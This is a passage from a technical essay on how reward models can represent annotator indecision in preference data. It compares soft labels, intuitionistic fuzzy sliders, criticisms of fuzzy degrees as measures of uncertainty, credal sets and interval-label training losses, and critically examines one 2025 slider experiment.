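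The developer could also train on the label 0.643 but multiply the loss by 0.70, so that pairs with more hesitation have less influence on the network. This too amounts to dropping the 30 answers, because 100 judgments at a weight of 0.70 have the same effect as 70 at full weight.

*SENIOR* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning from human preferences, uses the simplest soft label, 0.5, for pairs that a person calls incomparable. Christiano and colleagues discarded such pairs.

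Degrees can help when individual annotators use intermediate values. In the kidney experiments, forced choices made a difference of one drink a week look decisive. If 100 annotators could each say instead that one patient is better to degree 0.6, with opposition at 0.4, the average label would be 0.60 and the learned gap only 0.405. Reinforcement learning responds to the size of gaps, so this smaller gap may be closer to what people want.

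However, a reward model trained on fuzzy degrees no longer predicts choices. Its loss function treats 0.60 as a frequency, so the model learns the same reward gap between A and B from 100 people who all find A slightly better as from 60 who prefer A and 40 who prefer B. In a forced choice, the first group might pick A every time.

### An experiment with sliders

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025) applies Atanassov's sets to comparing chatbot responses. Du randomly divided fifteen professional annotators into three groups of five. One group chose between two responses, another used a five-point scale, and the third used sliders. Each group judged the same 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, covering helpfulness, safety and summaries.

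Annotators in the slider group rated their support for and opposition to each response from 0 to 100%, and the interface displayed the remainder as hesitation. In the guidelines, Du suggested support and opposition values of (0.8, 0.1) for a clear preference, (0.4, 0.4) for a neutral view and (0.3, 0.2) for uncertainty. Du then trained preference models on each group's data and used the models for RLHF.

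| Reported result | Two-way choice | Five-point scale | Sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Consistency with own answers a week later | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Seconds per example | 45.2 | 52.8 | 38.1 |
| Accuracy of the preference model | 74.2% | 75.8% | 78.9% |
| Calibration measure | 0.156 | 0.142 | 0.098 |
| Win rate against a baseline after RLHF | 62.3% | 65.1% | 69.9% |

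The sliders do best on every row, assuming that a lower calibration figure is better. There are good reasons to doubt most of this advantage, starting with the agreement scores. Du measures agreement between slider users by the distance between their answers, but does not name the measure used for the other two groups. A distance-based score gives partial credit for close answers, while two people who choose different responses simply disagree.

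The printed formula also inflates the score. It adds up the distances between all pairs of annotators and divides by $k(k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of annotators. That is twice the number of pairs, so the formula subtracts only half the average distance from 1. With five annotators, the score cannot fall below 0.60 however much they disagree. If they set their sliders at random, with every permitted combination equally likely, the average distance would be 0.365 and the score 0.82. Du reports 0.82 for the safety data and 0.79 overall. If Du used the formula as printed, the slider group agreed no better than annotators who set their sliders at random would.

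The groups are too small to separate the effect of the sliders from the habits of the people who used them. Du reports standard deviations for consistency of 0.12 in the two-way group and 0.08 in the slider group. If these describe differences between annotators, a 95% confidence interval for the improvement of 0.11 runs from about −0.04 to 0.26. Thousands of examples do not make up for the small groups, because the same five people judged all of them.

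The timing is also surprising, since setting four sliders takes more work than clicking once. Du suggests that annotators save time when they can express uncertainty instead of having to decide. That is possible, but a five-point scale also has a middle option, and the annotators who used one were the slowest.

Du gives the least detail about the results that would matter most to a developer, the better preference models and win rates. The paper gives no rule for turning slider positions into training labels, no confidence intervals for these results, and no information about whose judgments the test sets contain. A preference model tested on labels from the group it was trained on may score higher because those labels are easier to predict.

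Then there is the averaging operator. Du prints it as

$$s=\prod_i(1-s_i)^{w_i},\qquad o=1-\prod_i(1-o_i)^{w_i}.$$

The printed operator turns a single annotation of (0.8, 0.1) with full weight into (0.2, 0.1), so strong support becomes weak support. The standard operator returns (0.8, 0.1), as any average of one item should. Adding the missing "1 −" to the support formula fixes this case, but the operator still fails for the two annotators with opposite views. Support and opposition would both be 0.58, which adds up to more than 1 and makes hesitation negative. The mistake may be only in the printed formula, since Du's algorithm for combining several annotators uses plain weighted averages, which are sound.

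A deeper problem is that annotators use the sliders to rate each response separately, and the guidelines describe hesitation as being unsure about the quality of that response. An annotator may be sure that A is safe but dull and that B is useful but risky, report little hesitation about either, and still be unable to choose between them. Du also finds that hesitation correlates negatively with annotation quality (−0.73) and includes hesitation in a quality score. Filtering the data by that score would tend to discard the undecided answers that the method was designed to keep.

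A fairer trial would use many more annotators, give an additional group of them a "cannot decide" button, and test every reward model on the same new set of human choices. Without that group, researchers could not tell whether a real improvement came from fuzzy sets or from letting people abstain.

Little work applies fuzzy methods to reward models, and Du's experiment is the most direct attempt. Related work mostly concerns evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Fuzzy-Judge* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to judge clinical skills on four fuzzy criteria, including professionalism and ethical behaviour, and reports accuracy of 82 to 84% against human judges. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) adapts an older method for weighting criteria to evaluate language models. Research on fuzzy preference relations also continues in decision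 analysis, for example in *Least Absolute Deviation Utility for Trapezoidal Fuzzy Preference Relations* (2025).

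## Criticisms of fuzzy degrees as a measure of uncertainty

Even if a larger trial than Du's showed that sliders help annotators, it could not show that the sliders measure uncertainty about which response is better. Statisticians, logicians and philosophers have given several reasons to doubt that fuzzy degrees can measure this uncertainty, and some leading fuzzy theorists partly agree.

### Statements that depend on each other

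The annotator who has no idea which of two painkiller doses is right still knows that exactly one of them is, and therefore that one response is better. The annotator gives "A is better" and "B is better" a degree of 0.5 each. In the usual version of fuzzy logic, an "or" statement takes the larger of the degrees of its parts, so "A is better or B is better" gets only 0.5, although the annotator is certain of it. Probabilities avoid this error because whatever probability the annotator gives to A, the rest goes to B, so every probability in a set gives "A is better or B is better" the value 1.

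The smaller-degree rule for "and" has the same problem. Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel give an example in one of the replies printed with *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994). A plane has crashed in a remote place, and nobody knows whether a passenger survived. "Alive" and "dead" each get 0.5, so "both dead and alive" also gets 0.5.

A different rule for "or", the bounded sum, adds the two degrees and caps the total at 1. It gives the right answer for the painkiller, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. But it also gives 1 to "A is better or A is better", which means the same as "A is better" and should get 0.5. No rule that uses only the degrees of the parts can get both statements right, because each combines 0.5 with 0.5, but one should get 1 and the other 0.5.

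The philosopher Kit Fine made the same argument about vague words in 1975. Suppose a blob of colour is on the border between pink and red, so "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline. "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is borderline too, but "the blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. Comparisons connect statements about responses in a similar way. If response A is a little clearer than response B, then B cannot be clear while A is not. Yet if "A is clear" has degree 0.5 and "B is clear" has degree 0.4, fuzzy logic gives "B is clear and A is not" a degree of 0.4.

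Not every example of this kind works. Elkan describes a melon with evidence of strength 0.5 that it is red inside and evidence of strength 0.8 that it is green outside. Fuzzy logic gives "red inside and green outside" a strength of 0.5. Elkan thinks it should be higher, because the two signs together suggest a watermelon. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets reply that a probability could not be higher either, since two things are never more likely to be true together than the less likely one is alone.

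Dubois and Prade, however, agree with the critics on the main point. In *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* (Dubois and Prade, 2001), they trace the controversy to a confusion between degrees of truth and degrees of belief. The degree of truth of a compound statement can usually be computed from the degrees of its parts, but they argue that degrees of belief cannot be computed this way. Gaines (1978), in *Fuzzy and Probability Uncertainty Logics*, had already built a common basis for fuzzy logic and probability in which the degree of an "and" or "or" statement does not depend only on the degrees of its parts.

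Dubois and Prade represent uncertainty with *possibility theory*, which gives each statement two numbers. Its possibility measures how well the statement fits what a person knows, and its necessity is 1 minus the possibility of the opposite. The annotator with the painkiller question gives "A is better" a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, and does the same for "B is better". "One of them is better" then has possibility 1 and necessity 1, as it should, and "both are better" has possibility 0. The possibility of an "or" statement is still the larger of its parts' possibilities, but there is no general rule for calculating the possibility of an "and" statement from those of its parts.

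Possibility theory, however, cannot express the range from 0.45 to 0.75 in the running example. Dubois (2001) notes that possibilities can encode families of probabilities. Read this way, a possibility is an upper limit on a probability. If A could get anything from 45% to 75% of the votes in a forced choice, the upper limits are 0.75 for A and 0.55 for B. But possibility theory normally requires at least one outcome to have a possibility of 1, so with two outcomes it can express only ranges that reach 0 or 1, such as 0.45 to 1.

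### Elkan's theorem

Elkan (1993) made the more drastic claim that an apparently reasonable version of fuzzy logic reduces to ordinary true-or-false logic. The argument starts from four rules: "X and Y" gets the smaller of the two degrees, "X or Y" gets the larger, "not X" gets 1 minus the degree of X, and logically equivalent statements get the same degree.

In ordinary logic, "it is not the case that X holds without Y" (¬(X ∧ ¬Y)) is equivalent to "either Y holds or neither does" (Y ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y)). The theorem is that if fuzzy logic also treats them as equivalent, the degrees of any two statements are either equal or add up to 1. At most two different degrees are then possible, and they are 0 and 1 if any statement is completely true.

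To prove this, write x and y for the degrees of X and Y. The two sides of the equivalence have the degrees

$$\max(1-x,\;y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\bigl(y,\;\min(1-x,\,1-y)\bigr).$$

If x is less than y and y is at most 0.5, the first is 1 − x and the second is 1 − y. These differ, so no two statements can have such degrees. The same argument applies after swapping X and Y or replacing either with its negation. Together, the eight versions rule out every pair of degrees except those that are equal or add up to 1.

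George Klir and Bo Yuan object that the proof needs eight equivalences, while the theorem mentions only one. This gap is easy to repair, because an equivalence that holds for all statements also holds when one swaps or negates the statements.

The more serious objection is that fuzzy logic does not accept the equivalence. In the running example, let X be "B is better", with degree 0.25, and Y be "A is better", with degree 0.45. The first side of the equivalence then has degree 0.75 and the second has degree 0.55. Elkan treats such a mismatch as a problem for the degrees, while fuzzy logicians take it as proof that the equivalence is not a law of their logic.

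The second side comes out lower because, multiplied out, it is the first side joined by "and" to "A is better or A is not better". Ordinary logic counts that extra part as always true, by the law of excluded middle, but fuzzy logic gives it the larger of 0.45 and 0.55. Enrique Ruspini points out that Elkan could have assumed this law directly and reached the same collapse in one line. If y is the degree to which A is better, the law requires the larger of y and 1 − y to equal 1, which happens only when y is 0 or 1.

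Dubois, Prade and Smets add that nobody in the fuzzy literature had seriously proposed keeping all the equivalences of ordinary logic. If "tall" is true of a man of 1.75 metres to degree 0.5, "not tall" is also true of him to degree 0.5, and "tall or not tall" should not be completely true of him. In *On Elkan's theorems*, Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) give much simpler proofs of the theorems and use them to argue that Elkan's claims are unwarranted.

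Elkan anticipated part of this reply by pointing out that intuitionistic logic also rejects the law of excluded middle, and its equivalences still cause the collapse. Elkan accepts that fuzzy logic survives if it keeps only the equivalences that follow from its own rules, but thinks these allow too little reasoning. Ruspini lists the laws that remain, which include distributivity, double negation and De Morgan's laws.

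Defenders of fuzzy logic are right that Elkan's theorem reveals no contradiction in it. But the lack of a law of excluded middle matters if the degrees are supposed to measure uncertainty. An annotator who does not know the correct painkiller dose still knows that A either is better or is not, so it is wrong to give "A is better or A is not better" a degree of 0.55. In *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, Serchuk rejects Elkan's argument but holds that fuzzy logicians still have to explain why their logic suits vagueness and uncertainty.

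### Lindley's argument from scoring rules

In 1982, the statistician Dennis Lindley argued that any sensible measure of uncertainty must be a probability or convertible into one. His argument uses *scoring rules*, formulas that penalise a stated number according to what happens. A common rule squares the error, so someone who gives a statement the number x receives a penalty of (1 − x)² if it is true and x² if it is false.

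Suppose someone gives "A is better" 0.45 and "B is better" 0.25, and an expert later establishes which one is better. The total penalty is 0.365 if it is A and 0.765 if it is B. Had the person stated 0.60 and 0.40, the penalties would have been 0.32 and 0.72. The new numbers do better in both cases, so the old ones are *inadmissible*. (They also happen to be the numbers that a developer gets by splitting the 30 undecided answers evenly.)

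Bruno de Finetti had used the squared penalty to argue that degrees of belief must be probabilities. According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, de Finetti showed that this argument and a parallel one from gambling lead to the same requirement. Lindley allowed a much wider class of penalties. Molinari (2023), in *Towards the Inevitability of Non-classical Probability*, sets out the assumptions, which amount to the following:

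- A person gives each statement a single number, and each statement is either true or false.
- The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate statements.
- A set of numbers is inadmissible if another set never does worse and sometimes does better.
- One number is the only admissible one for a certain falsehood, and a higher number is the only admissible one for a certain truth.
- The numbers come from a bounded range, and the penalty changes smoothly with the number. Its slope is zero at no more than one point for true statements, and likewise for false ones.

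Write f₁(x) for the penalty when a statement is true and f₀(x) for the penalty when it is false. Suppose a person gives x to "A is better" and y to "A is not better", then changes them by small amounts h and k. The total penalty changes by

$$f_1'(x)\,h+f_0'(y)\,k\quad\text{if A is better,}\qquad f_0'(x)\,h+f_1'(y)\,k\quad\text{if not.}$$

The person can almost always choose h and k to make both changes negative, which would make the original numbers inadmissible. The only exception is when $f_1'(x)f_1'(y)=f_0'(x)f_0'(y)$. With a little algebra, this condition becomes P(x) + P(y) = 1, where

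$$P(x)=\frac{f_0'(x)}{f_0'(x)-f_1'(x)}.$$

Similar steps give the other laws of probability. The stated numbers need not obey those laws themselves, but their transformed values P(x) must.

With squared penalties, P(x) is x. If the penalties are cubes, (1 − x)³ and x³, someone who thinks three responses are equally likely to be the best should state 0.414 for each to minimize the expected penalty. Those numbers add up to 1.24, so they are not probabilities, but the transform P turns each into one third.

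Lindley concluded that possibility measures and several other alternatives to probability are inadmissible. In *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*, Lindley (1987) went on to claim that probability can do anything the alternatives can, and do it better.

The fullest reply, *On the Scoring Approach to Admissibility of Uncertainty Measures in Expert Systems* (Goodman, Nguyen and Rogers, 1991), shows that many fuzzy rules for "or" are admissible. One family raises the two degrees to the power n, adds them, caps the sum at 1 and takes the nth root. With n = 2, the annotator with the painkiller question can give each response a degree of 0.707 and "one of them is better" a degree of 1.

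This supports fuzzy degrees less than it seems to. Squaring 0.707 gives 0.5, so the degrees are ordinary probabilities on another scale. The rule also applies only to statements that exclude each other. This restriction rules out cases like "A is better or A is better", but it also means that the degrees of the parts are not always enough to determine the degree of the combined statement.

Goodman and colleagues agree with Lindley that the larger-degree rule is inadmissible. The running example shows why, if the vote shares serve as degrees and the undecided answers count as ties. "A is better" has degree 0.45. "B is not better" means that A is better or the responses are tied, so its degree is the larger of 0.45 and 0.30, which is also 0.45. Any transform of degrees into probabilities must give these two statements the same probability, so their opposites must also be equally probable. But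 "A is not better" has degree 0.30 and "B is better" has degree 0.25, and no increasing transform gives those two degrees the same probability.

As n grows, the admissible rules approach the larger-degree rule. With three outcomes and n = 50, the results differ by at most about 0.02. Goodman and colleagues regard this as a partial defence of possibility measures. However, their general result assumes that every outcome has a degree below 1, whereas possibility theory normally gives at least one outcome a degree of 1.

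Goodman and colleagues also show that if the penalties are combined in some way other than addition, an admissible measure may not be convertible into a probability. Addition is a natural assumption for reward models because they are already trained with cross-entropy loss, which is a scoring rule summed over judgments. The transform for this rule leaves x unchanged, so a network does best by outputting probabilities.

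A fuzzy logician can object to the assumption that every statement is either true or false. Molinari extends the argument to several other logics, including intuitionistic logic, one in which statements can be both true and false, and a version of fuzzy logic. "A or not A" no longer has to get the value 1. But the transformed numbers must still satisfy

$$P(X\text{ and }Y)+P(X\text{ or }Y)=P(X)+P(Y).$$

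The usual fuzzy rules pass this test because the smaller degree plus the larger degree always equals the sum of the two. They still fail in the painkiller example. The annotator knows that the responses cannot both be better, so the "and" statement must get 0. If each response gets a probability of 0.5, the "or" statement must then get 1.

Molinari's result also keeps part of the original assumption, because it allows a statement to have many truth statuses but requires the ideal belief about it to be either 0 or 1. It therefore leaves out the case that matters most to fuzzy logicians, in which the ideal belief about a half-true statement is 0.5. *Betting on Fuzzy and Many-valued Propositions* (Milne, 2009) uses a betting argument for logics that obey the sum rule above, and defends Zadeh's formulas for the probability of fuzzy events. On Zadeh's definition, truth comes in degrees, but uncertainty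 about who is reading a response still follows the rules of probability. If the response is clear to degree 0.8 for engineers and 0.3 for everyone else, and the reader is equally likely to be either, the probability that it is clear is the average, 0.55.

The chapter *Scoring rules* objects more generally that proofs of this kind always contain a hidden assumption that probability is necessary. Lindley's requirement of a single number is one premise open to question, because it excludes sets of probabilities from the start, although scoring rules for ranges raise difficulties of their own. Lindley's argument still shows what people must give up if they don't use probabilities, even though it doesn't show that everyone must use them. This is useful to a developer who already judges predictions by a summed loss.

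### What a degree of 0.45 measures

A probability of 0.45 can be tested. If a reward model assigns it to each of a thousand events, about 450 of them should happen. But if an annotator reports that "A is better" holds to degree 0.45, no later event would show that the degree should have been 0.55. The decision analyst Simon French made this criticism of fuzzy methods in the 1980s, as did the statisticians Michael Laviolette and John Seaman in the 1990s. In their view, fuzzy theorists had not agreed on what to observe in order to measure a degree.

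B. Chandrasekaran, in another reply to Elkan, asks what could count as evidence for fuzzy set theory. If it is a theory of psychology, it has to predict how people combine vague judgments, and Chandrasekaran cites research that casts doubt on whether it does. If it is more like arithmetic, its rules have to describe something they can be checked against. Chandrasekaran suspects that there is no general rule for combining uncertain judgments. When Chandrasekaran's team modelled how physicians reach a diagnosis, the physicians combined evidence differently depending on the context and the purpose.

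Practical success does not show that fuzzy degrees measure uncertainty correctly, either. Mycin, an early medical expert system, attached numerical certainty factors to its conclusions. Chandrasekaran recounts an experiment in which researchers made these numbers much coarser, and Mycin solved the same cases just as well because its knowledge was robust enough that the exact numbers hardly mattered. Fuzzy logic's best-known successes are control systems for products such as cameras. Abe Mamdani, a pioneer of that work, writes that these successes cannot prove the logic correct, any more than working circuits prove that Boole's logic describes thought. Similarly, giving annotators sliders could improve a reward model even if the numbers on the sliders meant little.

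One reply from Dubois, Prade and Smets is that a degree can measure similarity to a typical case. In some fuzzy control systems, it measures how close an input is to the values that are typical for a rule. A developer could apply this to annotation by showing people one perfectly clear response and one completely unclear one, then asking how close a new response comes to the clear one. People who see the same two examples should give similar answers, and the developer can check whether they do.

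Agreement on the order of responses would not show that the numbers are meaningful, though. Christian Freksa, who defends fuzzy logic against Elkan, says Zadeh chose numerical degrees largely for formal reasons. Freksa thinks such numbers are hardly justified for human concepts and that an ordering, perhaps incomplete, may be more appropriate, but comparing responses already gives the developer an ordering.

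The *likelihood reading* gives fuzzy degrees a definite meaning by defining the degree to which a response is clear as the probability that a reader will call it clear. If 60 of 100 readers do, the degree is about 0.6, and the developer can test this on 100 new readers. The name comes from statistics, where a likelihood is the probability of one fixed observation, here the word "clear", under different conditions.

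The likelihood reading solves the problem of meaning, but the usual fuzzy rules then hold only in special cases. The rule for "and" takes the smaller degree. If 60 of 100 readers call a response "clear" and 40 of those 60 also call it "very clear", the rule correctly gives 40 who accept both. But if 60 call it "clear" and 40 call it "accurate", anywhere from none to 40 may accept both. The rule for "or" takes the larger degree. In the running example, 45 annotators said that A is better and 25 said that B is better, so the share who said that one of them is better is 0.70, but the rule gives 0.45. On the likelihood reading, degrees are also the same vote shares that tie models already predict.

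### Vague criteria and uncertain preferences

Elkan's theorem is not a problem for degrees that describe a vague criterion such as clarity, because "clear or not clear" need not be completely true of a borderline response. Lindley's argument does not apply directly either, since no later discovery makes a half-clear response fully clear or fully unclear. Fine's objection still holds if a developer combines related statements with the usual rules for "and" and "or", but a weighted average of separate criteria avoids those rules. The developer also has to give the numbers a meaning, either with example responses or by counting how many readers apply a word such as "clear".

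The problem with compound statements is decisive when a degree is supposed to describe uncertainty about which response is better, and Dubois and Prade concede this. Elkan's theorem adds little more than another example of the problem. Lindley's argument is strong for a developer who wants single numbers and adds up the losses, because the only admissible degrees are then probabilities, perhaps on an unusual scale. The lack of an agreed meaning is also more damaging when degrees describe uncertainty, because nobody can check whether annotators or reward models are overconfident if their degrees don't predict anything.

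## Modelling indecision as a set of probabilities

Modelling indecision as a set of probabilities removes Lindley's requirement of a single number for each statement but keeps the laws of probability. A developer who does not know how the 30 undecided annotators would have chosen can keep every probability their choices might have produced.

### Credal sets and their bounds

A *credal set*, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means it contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" means it includes its boundary. All members are admissible and none has more weight than another, so distributions in the middle of the set are no more likely than those at the edge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a credal set to a committee whose members each hold one precise opinion.

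An event's *lower probability* is the smallest value that any member gives it, and its *upper probability* is the largest. Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen (2022), in *Skeptical inferences in multi-label ranking with sets of probabilities*, define them as

$$\underline P(E)=\inf_{P\in\mathcal P}P(E),\qquad \overline P(E)=\sup_{P\in\mathcal P}P(E),$$

where $\mathcal P$ is the credal set. The lower probability of an event is always 1 minus the upper probability of its opposite. If the probability that A wins a forced choice lies between 0.45 and 0.75, the probability that B wins lies between 0.25 and 0.55.

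The statistician Peter Walley interpreted the bounds as betting rates, as Bernard (2006) explains in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*. Someone whose bounds for A are 0.45 and 0.75 would pay up to 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if A wins, and would sell that ticket for 75 cents or more. At prices in between, they need not buy or sell.

The bounds describe the set completely when there are two outcomes, but may not when there are three or more. The encyclopedia gives the example of an urn with 30 red marbles and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probabilities of drawing blue and of drawing yellow can each be anything from 0 to 2/3. But every member of the set gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, which nobody could work out from the two ranges alone.

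### An interval label for the running example

An *interval label* gives a lower and an upper probability that A is better. In the running example it is [0.45, 0.75], the range that a forced choice could produce if the 70 annotators with a preference kept it. The reward gap can then be anything from −0.201 to 1.099, so the label does not determine which response should get the higher reward.

Carranza Alarcón and Nguyen list three sources of credal sets. Some learning methods produce them directly, some analysts draw them around an initial estimate, and others derive them from incomplete data without assuming how the data became incomplete. The interval label here comes from the third source. A developer with more information can narrow the interval. For example, if a pilot study showed that at least 12 of every 30 undecided annotators go to each side when forced to choose, the interval would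 shrink to [0.57, 0.63].

Levi distinguished two situations in which someone might use a range: they have a precise degree of belief but cannot report it exactly, or they know their own mind and have no precise degree of belief to report. He considered the second more interesting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* quotes a passage in which he says that declining to give a number may come from a clear and cool judgment of the evidence. Walley likewise distinguished a correct but unknown probability from an indeterminate one.

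The distinction affects whether the developer should use further data to replace the interval with a single number. If the developer only wants to predict forced choices, there is a correct number between 0.45 and 0.75, and a second group of annotators without the undecided button would reveal it. But annotators torn between safety and usefulness may have no view about which response is better overall. A forced choice would then show how they pick when they have to, and replacing the interval with that result would again hide their indecision.

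### Allowing for small samples

The interval would also be [0.45, 0.75] if only 20 annotators had judged the pair and split 9, 5 and 6, although 20 judgments are much weaker evidence. Walley's *imprecise Dirichlet model* (1996) widens the interval when there are few judgments. A conventional Bayesian analysis of vote shares in effect adds imaginary votes to the real ones to represent the analyst's prior assumptions, so the result depends on how the analyst divides the imaginary votes among the options. Walley fixes only the number of imaginary votes, s, and allows every possible division.

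If A has a of the n votes, the lower probability that the next vote goes to A is a/(n + s), and the upper probability is (a + s)/(n + s). With u undecided answers that could also go either way, the bounds are

$$\underline P=\frac{a}{n+s},\qquad \overline P=\frac{a+u+s}{n+s}.$$

The table uses s = 2.

| Votes for A, for B, undecided | Lower probability of A | Upper probability of A |
|---|---|---|
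| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 9, 5, 6 | 0.409 | 0.773 |
| 45, 25, 30 | 0.441 | 0.755 |
| 4,500, 2,500, 3,000 | 0.450 | 0.750 |
| 500, 500, 0 | 0.499 | 0.501 |

The interval distinguishes a lack of votes (first row) from an even split of a thousand votes (last row), which a Bradley-Terry output of 0.5 does not. In the three rows with 30% undecided, adding votes removes the width due to the small sample but not the width due to indecision.

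Most pairs in a reward model's training set have a single judgment, as in the second row, so the probability could be anywhere from 0.333 to 1. An interval that wide is almost useless without a network that generalises from similar pairs.

Bernard recommends setting s to 1 or 2. If s is close to 0, a single vote for A makes A's probability almost 1, and if s is huge, the bounds hardly move however many votes arrive. One argument for an s of at least 1 uses an example in which a researcher observes eight successes in ten trials and tests whether the long-run success rate exceeds one half. Standard tests give p-values from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on when the experimenter planned to stop and how the test treats results exactly as extreme as the observed one. With s at 1, the lower and upper probabilities that the rate is one half or less are also 0.011 and 0.055.

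The model's predictions also don't depend on how many buttons the form has. A common Bayesian rule adds one imaginary vote per button. After one vote for A, it gives A a probability of 0.5 on a form with three buttons and 0.4 on a form with four. Walley's bounds stay the same if the developer splits "undecided" into "equal" and "torn".

These bounds describe the next vote, averaged over what the true vote shares might be, so they widen only slightly for a small sample. They are not confidence limits, so a developer who wants limits on A's share among all potential annotators also has to look at the spread around each bound. For the same imaginary votes, 95% limits run from about 0.35 to 0.83 with the 100 judgments and from about 0.22 to 0.92 with the 20.

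The imprecise Dirichlet model also works only if the developer is prepared to treat decided votes as correct. Some of the divisions that Walley allows amount to near-certainty, before any votes, that nobody prefers A. If votes are recorded reliably, a single vote for A refutes this. But if annotators sometimes click the wrong button, someone who began with that near-certainty can attribute every vote for A to misclicks, and the lower bound stays at 0 however many votes come in.

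### The same interval from a tie model

The Rao-Kupper model already contains this interval. It gives an annotator a probability of σ(Δ − α) of picking A, where Δ is the reward gap and α the threshold. This is also the lower probability that A wins a forced choice, because everyone who is undecided might pick B. The upper probability is 1 minus the probability of picking B:

$$1-\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)=\sigma(\Delta+\alpha).$$

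In log-odds, the two bounds are Δ − α and Δ + α. With the fitted gap of 0.449 and threshold of 0.650, they are −0.201 and 1.099, the same as the ends of the interval label.

A Rao-Kupper model is therefore a credal model in which every pair's interval has the same width in log-odds, 2α, which is 1.30 in the running example. Letting each response's reward vary independently by up to α/2, here 0.325, on either side of a central value gives the same intervals. Davidson's model also implies an interval for each pair, but its width depends on the reward gap. With the running example's tie parameter, the width is 1.28 when the rewards are equal and 1.79 when they differ by 3.

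Intuitionistic fuzzy sets produce the same two numbers as well, as the support for "A is better" and 1 minus the opposition to it.

The three models stop agreeing on more complicated statements, such as "A is better or B is better". A tie model gives this statement a probability of 0.70, the share of annotators who pick a side, while the credal set gives it 1. The usual rule for "or" in intuitionistic fuzzy sets takes the larger support and the smaller opposition of the two parts, which gives a range from 0.45 to 0.75. The answers differ because 0.30 means something different in each model. In a tie model, it is the probability that an annotator presses the undecided button. In the credal set, it is the distance between the lower and upper bounds on the probability that A is better, and in the fuzzy set it is a degree of hesitation.

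Unlike a Rao-Kupper model with a single threshold, a credal model can also assign intervals of different widths to different pairs. For example, the interval could be wide for Messerli and Reuter's choice between law and art and narrow for the choice between their two law firms.

### Training a reward model on an interval

Cross-entropy loss compares the predicted probability p with a single label μ, but an interval label doesn't specify which μ to use. The loss is linear in μ, so its largest and smallest values over an interval occur at the endpoints and are easy to compute.

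One option is to minimise the worst-case loss. If the model predicts more than 0.5, the least favourable label in the running example is 0.45, which pulls the prediction down. If it predicts less than 0.5, the least favourable label is 0.75, which pulls it up. Training therefore ends at 0.5, where the loss is 0.69 for every label. This removes the lean towards A, and the mirror image of the running example, with 25 votes for A and 45 for B, would produce the same result. Worst-case training preserves a lean only if the whole interval lies on one side of 0.5. For the interval [0.6, 0.8], it ends at 0.6.

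Best-case training, by contrast, moves a model that predicts more than 0.5 towards the label 0.75 and a model that predicts less towards 0.45. The 30 undecided annotators therefore count as votes for whichever response the model already favoured. The loss is lower at 0.75 than at 0.45 (0.56 against 0.69), but a model that starts below 0.5 will not get there unless something else raises its prediction above 0.5.

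Best-case training ends at the edge of the interval because cross-entropy includes the entropy of the label as well as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between label and prediction. Labels close to 0 or 1 have less entropy, so best-case training selects them even when another label is just as close to the prediction. Subtracting the entropy leaves a loss that is zero for every prediction inside the interval and moves any other prediction towards the nearer end.

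| Loss | Where training on this pair ends | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy, undecided answers split evenly | 0.60 | 0.405 |
| Worst case over the interval | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best case, starting above one half | 0.75 | 1.099 |
| Best case, starting below one half | 0.45 | −0.201 |
| Zero inside the interval | Anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75 | −0.201 to 1.099 |

The last loss is the most faithful to the label, because it does not force a preference that the annotators did not express. But a model that gives both responses the same reward already predicts 0.5, so it learns nothing from the 100 judgments, including their 45 to 25 lean. If most intervals in a dataset include 0.5, a model could satisfy all of those by giving every response the same reward.

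A developer can keep both the lean and the indecision by training two outputs with ordinary cross-entropy, one for each bound. A vote for A gives both outputs the label 1, a vote for B gives both the label 0, and an undecided answer gives the lower output 0 and the upper output 1. The average labels in the running example are 0.45 and 0.75, so the outputs settle at the two ends of the interval. Each pair needs only one judgment, as long as the network can learn from similar pairs. The Rao-Kupper model does the same thing but fixes the gap between the two outputs at 2α in log-odds.

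### A classifier with two heads

Wang and Chau (2026), in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation*, also train two outputs, but one minimises the worst-case loss and the other the best-case loss. Their image classifier has one shared network and two final layers, called the pessimistic head and the optimistic head respectively. All mixtures of the two heads' predictions form the classifier's credal set. The distance between the two predictions measures its uncertainty, and their average is its prediction when a single one is required.

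This method would not recover the interval in the running example's label. The pessimistic head would end at 0.5, and the optimistic head would end at 0.75 or 0.45, depending on where it started. The credal set would therefore be either [0.5, 0.75], with an average of 0.625, or [0.45, 0.5], with an average of 0.475, which favours B.

Wang and Chau avoid this problem by treating the share of annotators who chose the most popular class as a lower bound on that class's probability and leaving the remaining probability unassigned. In the running example, A has 64.3% of the 70 decided votes, so its label would be [0.643, 1]. With two classes, the pessimistic head learns 0.643, as if the developer had dropped the undecided answers. The optimistic head moves towards 1, as it would after a majority vote.

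This recipe discards the indecision, since 45 votes for A and 25 for B give the same label whether 30 annotators were undecided or none were. The width of the label comes from disagreement instead, as if the 25 people who chose B might have meant A. Counting "undecided" as a third class doesn't help much, because the label then allows A any probability between 45% and 100%. The recipe makes more sense for photographs, where there is usually a right answer and dissenting annotators may have made a mistake.

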